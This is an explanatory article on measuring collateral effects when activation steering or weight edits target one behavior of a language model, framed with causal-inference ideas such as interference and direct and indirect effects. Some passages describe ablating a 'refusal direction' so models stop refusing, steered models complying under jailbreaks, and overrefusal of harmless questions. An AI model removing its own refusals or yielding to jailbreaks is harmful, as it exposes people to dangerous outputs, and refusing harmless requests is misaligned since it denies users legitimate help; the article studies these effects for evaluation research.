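# Measuring collateral behavioral changes when a model intervention targets one attribute

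## What does it mean to change one behavior of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who build on these models often want to change one thing about the text, such as getting shorter answers or fewer refusals of harmless questions. The behavior they want to change is the target behavior, and every other behavior is a non-target behavior. Changing the target behavior alone is hard. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write that one popular method rarely changes only what its user intended.

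A cross-effect is the measured effect of an intervention on a non-target behavior, whether good or bad. Collateral damage consists of the cross-effects that are harmful by a stated standard. Statisticians and economists study a similar problem, in which treating one person, for instance with a vaccine, affects others. They call this effect a spillover, and their definitions and estimators for it may also apply to a single model with many behaviors.

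### Activations, layers and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For every token the model holds a long list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. The list as it stands at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer, usually written h. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the update as a plain sum:

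h at layer ℓ = h at layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next. Each layer adds to the running total instead of overwriting it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 16 remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

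An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that goes along with some behavior or concept, and the commonest way to find one is almost embarrassingly simple. An experimenter collects two contrasting sets of prompts, one that draws terse answers from the model and another that draws long-winded ones. The model runs on both. The experimenter records the activations at the same layer and token position, averages them within each set, and subtracts:

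r = (mean of h over the terse set) − (mean of h over the long-winded set)

This vector, r, is the difference of means, and dividing it by its length gives a unit direction v. The subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, such as language or subject matter, and leaves what differs. If the terse prompts are also more casual, v will include casualness as well as terseness, and no later step will remove it.

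Each layer and token position yields its own candidate vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice of computing them all and picking one. This requires little data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 100 items and kept half of them for testing. But finding a direction that works does not establish how the model represents the behavior. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that moves a model toward or away from refusal may be only one of several internal structures that matter for refusal.

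### Steering and ablation

Once an experimenter has a unit direction v, there are two basic things to do with it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push strengthens or weakens the behavior. Ong and colleagues apply the push at one layer and at every token position in both the prompt and the reply.

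Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. In the form that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use, it reads:

h' = h − (v·h)v

Here v·h is the dot product, a number that measures how far h extends along v. The dot product of v with the new activation is v·h − (v·h)(v·v), which is zero because v·v = 1 for a unit vector.

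As a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so that v·h = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the component along v from 2 to 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever component each activation has along v and leaves an activation with none unchanged. Steering with a negative α therefore can't replace ablation, because it will overshoot zero for some tokens and fall short for others.

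At the point of intervention, both operations leave the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. Other behaviors may still change, because later layers process the whole activation nonlinearly. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behavior through an unintended pathway.

Neither operation changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so setting α to zero restores the original model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs look right, so undoing it means going back to a saved copy. A direct weight edit also lasts, but the editor calculates a specific change and applies it to a few chosen weights. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, for example, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) used an editing method called MEMIT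 to make a model place the Louvre in Rome.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes steering as practical because it needs little data and little extra compute at run time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, add that its strength can be adjusted, unlike that of an instruction in the prompt. Steering is also less distinct from weight editing than it seems. Arditi and colleagues show that an ablation at every layer and token position can be replaced by a permanent weight edit that produces identical outputs. For measuring cross-effects, the change in behavior therefore matters more than where the change is stored.

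Concept erasure recurs in research on cross-effects. It changes a model's representations so that a classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept, such as gender, in them, or changes a generator so that it no longer produces the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the usual method for representations as a projection that removes a subspace tied to the concept. This is equivalent to ablating one or more directions.

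Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in each of 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well.

### A success that may still be a bad result

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how asking a chatbot to be concise affects its other qualities. They gave three models the openings of everyday and task-oriented conversations, with and without the added line "Please be concise in your response." An LLM judge (a language model that scores the output of other models) then compared the two replies and picked the one that showed more of a given quality.

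The intervention made replies more concise, as intended. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the data set aside for testing, the judge picked the instructed reply as more concise 81 percent of the time. But it picked the instructed reply as more expert only 28 percent of the time, where no effect would give about 50 percent. Across all three models and the full data, it picked the instructed reply as more expert 25.6 percent of the time and as more helpful 23.2 percent of the time, side effects that a developer who checked only for concision would have missed.

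Cho and colleagues produced the effect with a prompt rather than by editing activations, so their numbers do not apply directly to steering, although Ong and colleagues cite the same pairing when they introduce the side effects of steering. The replies were also short and synthetic, and they were rated by a model rather than by human users. A model may mark a reply down as inexpert because it is brief, even if nothing in it is wrong. Length probably does not explain the whole effect, because asking for "efficient" replies also shortened them, but the penalty on expertise was smaller (37.8 percent).

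An intervention that shortens a model's answers may also make them sound less expert. Whether that loss counts as damage depends on the use. It matters little for a bot that gives out shop opening hours. But if a shorter answer about drug interactions leaves out the caveats, it is worse for the user, even though the intervention shortened it as intended.

### Where to look for side effects

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish an intervention's efficacy (whether it changes the target behavior) from its specificity (whether it leaves other behaviors unchanged). They propose looking for failures of specificity in three places.

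General ability covers fluency and performance on tasks unrelated to the target. Researchers usually check it with a standard test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.8 percent on MMLU after one automatic method steered it toward concision, within five to ten points of its original score. That loss is modest, but MMLU does not measure how expert the model sounds.

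Behaviors closely related to the target need their own checks. Goyal and Daumé use the example of overrefusal, in which a safety-trained model refuses an innocent question, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a dangerous one. Steering should reduce these refusals without reducing refusals of requests that really are dangerous. A model could stop refusing dangerous requests entirely without any drop in its MMLU score.

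Finally, collateral changes can appear in the same related behavior under unusual inputs. A steered model may still refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when the request is put in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, steering failed most consistently on such inputs, even when the ordinary checks showed no problem.

Their other example concerns documents rather than refusal. A model should follow a document supplied with a question, even where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. Someone who steers a model to do this has to check that it still answers from memory when there is no document and that it ignores irrelevant documents. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship should not switch its answer to Kentucky because it was also given a sentence about Kentucky's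 1996 win.

Researchers have checked for collateral changes in general ability far more often than in related behaviors. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included some check of general ability, two included a check of related behaviors, and none included a check of related behaviors under unusual inputs.

### Causal effects and their averages

To say that steering made a reply less expert is to make a causal claim, and statisticians have a standard way of spelling such claims out. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces it to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923 and to Donald Rubin, who popularized it in the 1970s. Take some unit i, such as a patient or a field; for a language model, a single prompt will do. The unit has two potential outcomes. Yᵢ(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome without it,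 on the assumption that treating other units makes no difference to either. The causal effect on that unit is the difference:

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

We can never observe a patient's outcomes both with and without a drug, because the same person cannot take it and not take it at the same moment. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes a hypothetical way around this problem, using identical twins who differ only in the treatment.

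With a language model, an experimenter can compare two nearly identical cases by running the same prompt through the same weights twice, once with steering and once without. If the model always writes its highest-scoring token, its output involves no randomness, so any difference between the two outputs is due only to the steering strength α, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* points out.

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so two runs would differ even without an intervention. To account for this, Ravfogel and colleagues model each choice as adding a random number to every candidate token's score and picking the token with the highest total. They then reuse the same random numbers with the altered model to generate the text it would have written in place of the original. In one example, an edit intended to change the Louvre's city also changed its founding date and founder.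 The original model wrote that the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, while the edited model wrote that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

There is a catch, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. Other ways of describing the random choice give every token the same probability and yet pair the original and altered texts differently, so the effect on one particular reply depends partly on an assumption that no experiment can check. Averages escape the difficulty. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects:

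ATE = mean of [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = mean of Yᵢ(1) − mean of Yᵢ(0)

The right-hand side depends only on the two separate means, so it doesn't matter which steered reply is paired with which unsteered one. This is also why a drug trial can estimate an average effect from two groups of different people, as long as people are assigned to the groups at random.

Invented scores for four prompts, with expertise on a scale from 1 to 4, show the calculation:

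| Prompt | Expertise with steering, Y(1) | Expertise without steering, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Recipe | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Drug interaction | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Travel tip | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The average treatment effect on expertise is −0.5, a mild loss, but the answer about the drug interaction lost two points while the travel tip improved.

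## Can the behaviors of one model be treated as units that interfere with one another?

The table of four prompts listed two potential outcomes for each prompt, one with steering and one without. Two are enough only if steering the answer about the recipe doesn't change the answer to the tax question. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Luo, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Inference with interference between units in an fMRI experiment of motor inhibition*, quote David Cox's 1958 definition: the observation on one unit must be "unaffected by the particular assignment of treatments to the other units."

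The assumption can fail when a treatment literally spills over, as in the example Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) give in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* of fertilizer spilling from one plot of land into others. If the fertilizer works, the untreated plots grow better too, so comparing treated and untreated plots makes the fertilizer look weaker than it is. The error can also run the other way. Bowers, Fredrickson and Panagopoulos (2012), in *Reasoning about Interference Between Units*, imagine election observers whose arrival drives thugs out of one village and into another that has no observers. The second village gets worse, so a simple comparison exaggerates the observers' effect.

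Donald Rubin included Cox's assumption in a broader one, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *Causal Reasoning in Software Quality Assurance* (2024) defines SUTVA as the assumption that a unit's outcome under a given treatment is the same regardless of how the treatment was assigned or what treatments other units receive. Bowers and colleagues note that Rubin's version also rules out unrecorded varieties of a treatment. For example, if some of the plots marked "fertilized" got a stronger mix, "the yield with fertilizer" has no single value.

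Dropping the no-interference assumption means listing everyone's treatment. Let z = (z₁, …, z_N), where each entry is 1 for a treated unit and 0 for an untreated one, and let z₋ᵢ stand for all the entries except unit i's own. The outcome of unit i is then Yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ), and no interference means that

Yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ; z′₋ᵢ)

for every unit and any two ways of treating the others. If the equation fails for even one unit, there is interference. Ten plots then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes each, where before they had two. Bowers and colleagues point out that the theory of potential outcomes never required no interference. The assumption enters when an analyst writes Y(1) and Y(0) and leaves everyone else out of the notation.

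### Behaviors as units

To apply this to a language model, keep the set of prompts fixed and let each behavior on some list be a unit. The entry zⱼ records whether the experimenter steers behavior j, and the outcome Yⱼ(z) is the model's average score on that behavior over the prompts. This outcome may depend on the whole vector z. With just two behaviors there are four possible assignments, shown here with invented scores on a scale from 1 to 4:

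| Steered behaviors | Concision score | Expertise score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Concision only | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Expertise only | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Both | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Steering for concision lowers the expertise score from 3.0 to 2.5, although the experimenter did not steer for expertise. In the notation above, the treatment for expertise stays at 0, but its outcome changes with the treatment of another unit, concision, which is interference.

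Treating zⱼ as on or off is a simplification. Ong and colleagues tested each steered behavior at five strengths, so zⱼ is effectively a number in their experiment. They also steered only one behavior at a time, which covers the first three rows of the table but not the fourth. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j.

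### One unit with many outcomes?

One objection to treating behaviors as units is that interference arises between separate individuals, such as neighbors who catch a disease from one another. A doctor who gives a patient a pill and then records blood pressure, weight and sleep has one unit and three outcomes. If the pill lowers blood pressure and ruins sleep, it has a side effect, and nobody would say that blood pressure interfered with sleep. Steering looks much the same, since it applies one intervention to one model whose replies are then scored on many behaviors.

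In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) use the vocabulary of treatment and spillover to study a model steered toward several values, but concede that the analogy is "structural rather than exact". They write that spillover in the classical setting passes between different units, whereas in theirs it passes between dimensions of the same response.

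The objection holds for a single intervention. If an experimenter can only add the line "Please be concise," then expertise is a second outcome of that intervention. Cox's definition refers to the treatments of the other units, and expertise has no treatment of its own here.

The case changes once the experimenter can steer concision, expertise, both or neither. Each behavior then has its own entry in z, and asking whether its score depends on the other entries is exactly Cox's question. Such interventions exist. Pan and colleagues add several directions to the activation at once, each with its own strength:

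h' = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K

*EasyEdit2* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for steering, lists the ability to combine methods as an advantage of intervening at run time. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) similarly treats each feature that an experimenter can turn up or down as a possible treatment in a later experiment. Features here are components of the activations that an auxiliary network has separated out.

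In the potential-outcomes approach, units need not be separate bodies. *Causal programming* (2018) observes that the approach takes units as primitives and does not define them further. Luo and colleagues define a unit as "an opportunity to randomly apply or withhold a treatment." In their experiment, 58 people lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button whenever a dot on the screen turned into a circle. On about a quarter of the trials, chosen at random, an X then appeared and cancelled the instruction. The units were the 22,440 trials, and the cancelled trials were the treated ones. A ten-minute session contained about a hundred trials, and the participant's brain was still responding to one trial when the next began, so interference between units within the same person was very likely.

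The brain experiment is an imperfect precedent. Its trials came one after another, and each gave a separate measurement of activity in the same brain region. A language model's behaviors all have to be scored from the same text, each with its own rubric.

The two-behavior table could also be described as a factorial experiment, one that tries every combination of several treatments, with two outcomes. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) describes experiments of this kind on the database system Postgres and other software. The treatments were configuration settings, the outcomes were measurements of how a computation went, and the description doesn't need units that interfere. Both ways of describing the table produce the same function Yⱼ(z) and the same numbers. The language of interference also pairs each treatment with the one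 outcome it is supposed to change, and this pairing is needed to distinguish target from non-target behaviors.

The reply also covers only behaviors that someone can steer. Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviors and found directions that reliably changed 52 of them in each of two Gemma models and 47 in a Qwen model. One of the failures on the smaller Gemma model was strict adherence to a requested format, such as an exact number of bullet points. Steering another behavior may still change format adherence, but format adherence has no treatment of its own, so for now it is only an outcome. This could change, because the set of steerable behaviors depends on the layer and strength the researchers chose.

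### Where the analogy stays weak

Unlike the villagers in a field experiment, who exist before the economist arrives, the 67 behaviors exist as a set only because researchers wrote them down. Ong and colleagues fixed their list in advance and did not prune it to fit the results, which guards against one kind of bias but does not make the list a sample of a larger population. Sampling is not strictly necessary, because the framework that Aronow and colleagues describe works with a finite set of units and takes its randomness from how the experimenter assigns treatments, but any conclusion applies only to that set. Ong and colleagues' significance tests use the variation across 96 prompts, so they bear on how an entry in the matrix might change with other prompts, not on behaviors missing from the list.

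Averages over behaviors therefore depend on how the behaviors are divided. Suppose that steering for concision lowers expertise by 0.6 and leaves helpfulness and refusal unchanged. The average cross-effect on the three is −0.2. Another author might replace expertise with technical vocabulary, precision and confidence, each of which falls by 0.6. The average over all five is then −0.36, though neither the model nor the steering has changed. Averages are also hard to interpret because a point on the expertise rubric need not mean the same as a point on the refusal rubric.

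The behaviors' definitions also overlap. On the list of 67, "initiative" means volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for, and "minimal-answer tendency" means sticking to what the user asked for. Steering the smaller Gemma model toward minimal answers lowered its initiative by 0.90 points on the four-point scale, one of the largest cross-effects in that model. This drop seems unavoidable, because a reply can hardly score high on both behaviors. In this respect the two behaviors differ from units such as people, who can fall ill or stay well independently.

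Ong and colleagues checked whether pairs with overlapping definitions, such as initiative and minimal answers, account for their findings. They looked for pairs of behaviors that almost never scored high together in unsteered text. Depending on the model, these made up 12 to 18 percent of all pairs of steerable behaviors and almost the same share of the significant cross-effects. This check would miss near-synonyms, but similarity in the wording of the rubrics explained only a few percent of the variation in the cross-effect matrix. Overlapping definitions therefore don't produce the overall pattern, although any count of side effects still includes some pairs that overlap by definition.

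*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) provides better evidence that cross-effects can come from the model rather than the rubrics. After fine-tuning linked two behaviors, steering the models toward one also produced the other, which they never showed without steering. The second behavior did not appear in a Qwen model without this fine-tuning. The behaviors were defined the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from the weights.

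Some overlap between behaviors may even be welcome. Pan and colleagues distinguish leakage, in which two steering directions happen to overlap, from semantic correlation, in which two values are related in meaning and a user might expect them to move together. When they simply asked a model to answer as a social justice advocate, its emphasis on obligations to future generations also rose by 0.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale. They attribute this to themes the two values share in climate debates. A cross-effect matrix would record both kinds of movement in the same way.

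Rubin's ban on unrecorded varieties of a treatment is also a problem, because "steered toward social justice" can refer to quite different interventions. Pan and colleagues built one set of directions from classifiers that detect a value in a question and another from the change in activations when a persona prompt asks for that value. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two directions for the same value were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09 (1 would mean the same direction). An entry of 1 in the vector z therefore means little unless the experimenter also states the direction, layer and strength.

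### Running the same prompt again

Econometric methods for interference deal with a severe shortage of data. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* notes that even without interference, at least half of the information needed to calculate an individual effect is missing. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the usual reference is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Interference makes the shortage far worse. Bowers and colleagues simulate a network of 256 people, half of them treated, and count about 5.8 × 10⁷⁵ ways to assign the treatment, of which an experiment reveals the outcomes under only one.

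Much of this problem disappears when the experimenter can rerun a prompt. For each behavior they steered, Ong and colleagues generated twenty replies to every prompt, four at each of five steering strengths. They then fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores, whose slope measures how that prompt responds to steering. In a drug trial, this would mean giving the same patient five doses, four times each, and restoring the patient to the original condition between doses.

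*Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) explains that researchers experimenting on software can try every combination of treatments on every unit if they can restore the system's state between runs. It also warns that caches, which store earlier results for reuse, can make one run depend on the previous one. Leftover conversation history can do the same in a chatbot, so each run has to start from a clean context.

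Randomness in token sampling remains a minor problem. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that reusing the same random seed does not yield a true counterfactual when the two inputs differ in their number of tokens. Adding "Please be concise" to a prompt causes this problem, but steering avoids it because the prompt stays the same. Average effects are not affected with either method.

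Random assignment is therefore no longer needed for its main purpose, making the treated and untreated groups comparable, because the experimenter compares each prompt with itself. Uncertainty still comes from the choice of prompts and from errors by the judge. With 52 steerable behaviors, each on or off, there are also still about 4.5 quadrillion possible assignments. Steering one behavior at a time covers 53 of them, including the unsteered baseline. The experimenter could observe any one of the others, but only a tiny fraction of them in total.

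### Prompts as units

We can also treat prompts as the units, which is often more natural for a weight edit or fine-tuning. Let zᵢ indicate whether prompt i is among the examples used to change the model, and let Yᵢ(z) be the model's later answer to it. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answer to one can change its answers to others. For example, after the edit that made the model place the Louvre in Rome, an engineer who has checked "Where is the Louvre?" should also check "Who founded the Louvre?"

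Treating prompts as the units fits the textbook setup much better. Prompts can be drawn at random from a log of real use, each can have its own treatment, and the same scale can apply to all of them. The multiple-outcomes objection does not apply, because the answers to two prompts are as distinct as the yields of two plots.

Steering at run time, by contrast, doesn't change the weights, so steering the reply to one prompt has no effect on the reply to another in a separate conversation. The no-interference equation therefore holds across prompts in separate conversations, which justified the simple average over four prompts. It fails within a conversation because the model reads the steered first reply before it writes the second, much as the effect of one trial in the scanner carries over into the next.

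The key question is whether the treatment can be confined to one prompt, and where the change is stored is a poor guide to that. An engineer can ablate a direction for only some prompts, but writing the same ablation into the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did, applies it to every prompt.

### What the framing adds to a list of side effects

Luo and colleagues remark that for most researchers, interference is mainly an inconvenience that spoils the estimate they want. Here, interference is the quantity to be estimated. Vector notation specifies what was happening to the other behaviors at the time, which a plain list of side effects leaves out. In the invented table, steering for concision lowers the expertise score by 0.5 points when nothing else is steered, but by only 0.3 when expertise is steered too. Adding the single effects of −0.5 and +0.6 to the baseline of 3.0 predicts an expertise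 score of 3.1 when both are steered, but the table has 3.3. A developer who applies several steering directions at once needs the combined figure.

The literature on interference also distinguishes the ways a cross-effect can arise. Aronow and colleagues use the word contagion for cases in which one unit's outcome changes another's, as when a voter who decides to turn out persuades a housemate. A treatment may also reach the second unit by some other route. Both could happen in a language model. A shorter reply has less room for the caveats that make it sound expert, so concision itself causes that loss. Or the direction for concision may contain some casualness, which would spoil the tone of even a long reply. A better direction might fix the second problem but not the first, which comes with any short answer. The two are hard to tell apart because both attributes are scored from the same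 text.

The framing does not settle what belongs on the list of behaviors or which cross-effects count as damage.

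## How is collateral damage defined as a quantity?

A developer who wants to know which of two interventions does more damage needs a number for it. The candidates are easiest to compare on one small invented cross-effect matrix. Each entry is the change in a behavior's average score when an experimenter steers one behavior and leaves the other two alone:

| Steered behavior | Effect on concision | Effect on uncertainty disclosure | Effect on refusal |
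|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Uncertainty disclosure means telling the user how uncertain an answer is. Each row of the three-by-three matrix lists one intervention's effects on the three behavior scores. The diagonal entries are the interventions' effects on their own targets, and the other six are cross-effects. We assume for now that effects are additive, so steering two behaviors at once changes each score by the sum of its entries in the two rows.

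### Four effects from vaccine trials

Epidemiologists faced this problem early because a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. In *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, Halloran (2024) explains the resulting effects using two populations, one where some people get the vaccine (A) and one where nobody does (B).

- The direct effect compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people inside A.
- The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in A with unvaccinated people in B.
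- The total effect compares vaccinated people in A with unvaccinated people in B.
- The overall effect compares the average person in A with the average person in B.

An ordinary vaccine trial estimates only the direct effect. Halloran reports that in the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill over nearly equal periods of observation, an efficacy of 95 percent. That figure leaves out any infections that vaccinated people would have passed on to others.

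Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran put the four effects into symbols in 2008. They imagined a trial in two stages, which first assigns each group a share α of members to treat and then picks those members at random. Members of one group may affect each other but not members of another group. Let Ȳ(1; α) be the average outcome of treated members when the share is α, Ȳ(0; α) that of untreated members, and Ȳ(α) that of everyone. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, subtract the treated outcome from the untreated one, because a vaccine is supposed to lower the number of infections. Steering is usually supposed to raise a score, so the signs here are the other way round:

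Direct effect = Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α)

Indirect effect = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; 0)

Total effect = Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; 0)

Overall effect = Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(0)

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is a weighted sum, α × total + (1 − α) × indirect, because a share α of the group experiences the total effect and the rest experience only the indirect effect.

For a language model, a group can be one run, with the model's behaviors as its members. Separate runs don't affect each other, so the assumption about groups holds. Suppose the experimenter steers one of the three behaviors, chosen at random, so that α = 1/3. Steering uncertainty disclosure raises its own score by 0.8, which is the total effect. Steering concision instead lowers the disclosure score by 0.3, and steering refusal raises it by 0.2. The average of these two changes, −0.05, is the indirect effect. The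 overall effect is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × (−0.05), or about 0.23.

The direct effect is then 0.8 − (−0.05) = 0.85, which is 0.05 more than the value in the matrix. The difference comes from the experimental plan. Steering uncertainty disclosure means not steering concision or refusal, so the comparison mixes the effect of a unit's own treatment with the effect of withdrawing another one. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, call this a major drawback of the definition. Under such a plan, a unit could show a direct effect even if its own treatment had no effect on it.

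### The average direct and indirect effects

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by switching one unit's treatment on and off while every other unit keeps whatever treatment it happened to get. In the notation of the previous section, with n units, their two quantities are:

Average direct effect = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(zᵢ = 1; z₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(zᵢ = 0; z₋ᵢ)]

Average indirect effect = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} E[Yⱼ(zᵢ = 1; z₋ᵢ) − Yⱼ(zᵢ = 0; z₋ᵢ)]

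Here E is an average over the random treatments of the other units. The direct effect is the effect of a unit's treatment on that unit, and the indirect effect is the sum of its effects on all other units. Both are defined within a single experiment, whereas Hudgens and Halloran's indirect effect compares groups with different shares of treated members.

When effects are additive, the differences inside the brackets are the entries of the cross-effect matrix, whatever the other treatments are. The average direct effect in the example is (0.9 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3 = 0.9. The cross-effects in the three rows add up to −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so the average indirect effect is 0.

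Hu and colleagues justify their definition of the indirect effect with a theorem about Bernoulli designs, in which the experimenter decides each unit's treatment with a separate toss of a weighted coin. By this theorem, the average direct and indirect effects sum to the effect of slightly raising every unit's probability of treatment, measured as the change in the average outcome divided by the increase in probability.

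The proof is short. Because the coins are independent, the expected outcome of unit j is

πᵢ × E[Yⱼ(zᵢ = 1; z₋ᵢ)] + (1 − πᵢ) × E[Yⱼ(zᵢ = 0; z₋ᵢ)].

Unit j's expected outcome changes linearly with πᵢ, and the slope is the expected effect of unit i's treatment on unit j. Adding the slopes for every pair i and j and dividing by n gives the rate at which the average outcome changes when all the probabilities rise slightly together. The pairs with i = j make up the average direct effect, and the rest make up the average indirect effect. If treatments were not assigned independently, a change in πᵢ could also change who else gets treated, and the slope would no longer isolate the effect of unit i's treatment.

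Suppose the experimenter in the example raises the chance of steering each behavior from 0.5 to 0.6. Expected concision rises by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08, uncertainty disclosure by 0.07 and refusal by 0.12. The average rise is 0.09, which equals 0.1 × (0.9 + 0).

The sum makes sense when all units have the same outcome. Hu and colleagues give the example of housing vouchers, where one family's voucher may crowd out another buyer, and a government cares about the total number of homeowners. The total of a concision score and a refusal score has no comparable use. For behaviors, the average indirect effect is 0 because six cross-effects cancel. Their absolute values add up to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in the three rows, an average of 0.4 per intervention. An experimenter who reported only the 0.9 and the 0 would make it look as if the three interventions had no cross-effects.

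The figure of 0.4 also depends on the number of behaviors measured, because Hu and colleagues divide the total by n, the number of treatments, rather than by the n(n − 1) pairs. Dividing by the six pairs gives an average absolute cross-effect of 0.2. If that average stayed the same on a list of 67 behaviors, the figure per intervention would be 66 × 0.2 = 13.2, so this figure isn't comparable between experiments with lists of different lengths.

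An indirect effect here is the effect of treating one unit on the outcome of another, by any route. In studies of mediation, the same term means the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Under the definition used here, the average indirect effect of steering for concision includes both the caveats lost because replies are shorter and any loss from other traits mixed into the steering direction. If steering for uncertainty disclosure works partly by making replies longer, that part still belongs to the direct effect, even though it passes through length.

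### When a cross-effect is damage

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation, but it treats every change as a bad one. Steering for refusal raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.2 in the example, which a developer may welcome. A cross-effect becomes damage only once someone has stated which direction is harmful for each behavior, and a total requires a weight for each behavior as well. With wⱼ as the weight of behavior j, one way to write the damage from steering behavior i is

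Damageᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the size of the cross-effect if it goes in the harmful direction and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues make the harmful direction explicit in SteerScope, their set of tests for steering methods, by converting every metric so that higher is better. For example, the success rate of jailbreaks becomes the failure rate, and a bias score, which should be zero, becomes minus its distance from zero. The side effect is then the score without steering minus the score with steering, so a positive number is a loss. Weak steering sometimes produced gains on metrics it was not aimed at, and reversing the steering direction removed or reversed those gains.

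Refusal has no fixed harmful direction, because refusing a dangerous request is good and refusing a harmless one is bad. Suppose that a developer runs a chatbot for everyday medical questions, none of which it should refuse. A rise in refusal is then harmful, as is a fall in concision or uncertainty disclosure. The developer considers an overconfident medical answer three times as bad as a wordy answer or an unnecessary refusal, and sets the weights at 3 for uncertainty disclosure and 1 for each of the others. The same matrix now gives:

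| Steered behavior | Harmful cross-effects | Mean of the two | Worst case | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | Uncertainty disclosure −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | Concision −0.2, refusal +0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering for uncertainty disclosure does more damage than steering for concision by the mean and the same damage by the worst case, but steering for concision does nearly twice as much by the weighted sum. If the users sent dangerous requests instead, a fall in refusal would be the harm, and steering for concision would do the most damage by all three measures. Steering for refusal scores 0 in both cases, even though a medical chatbot is less useful when it refuses more questions. Its rise of 1.0 in refusal is the effect on the target, and a measure of collateral damage does not cover whether the target was a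 good choice.

The choice of measure depends on how losses across behaviors combine. The worst-case loss suits a developer who can't accept a large loss on any one behavior, such as refusal of dangerous requests, but it doesn't show how many other behaviors got worse. A mean reflects many small losses but can hide a single serious one. A weighted sum can express almost any set of priorities, but someone has to justify the weights.

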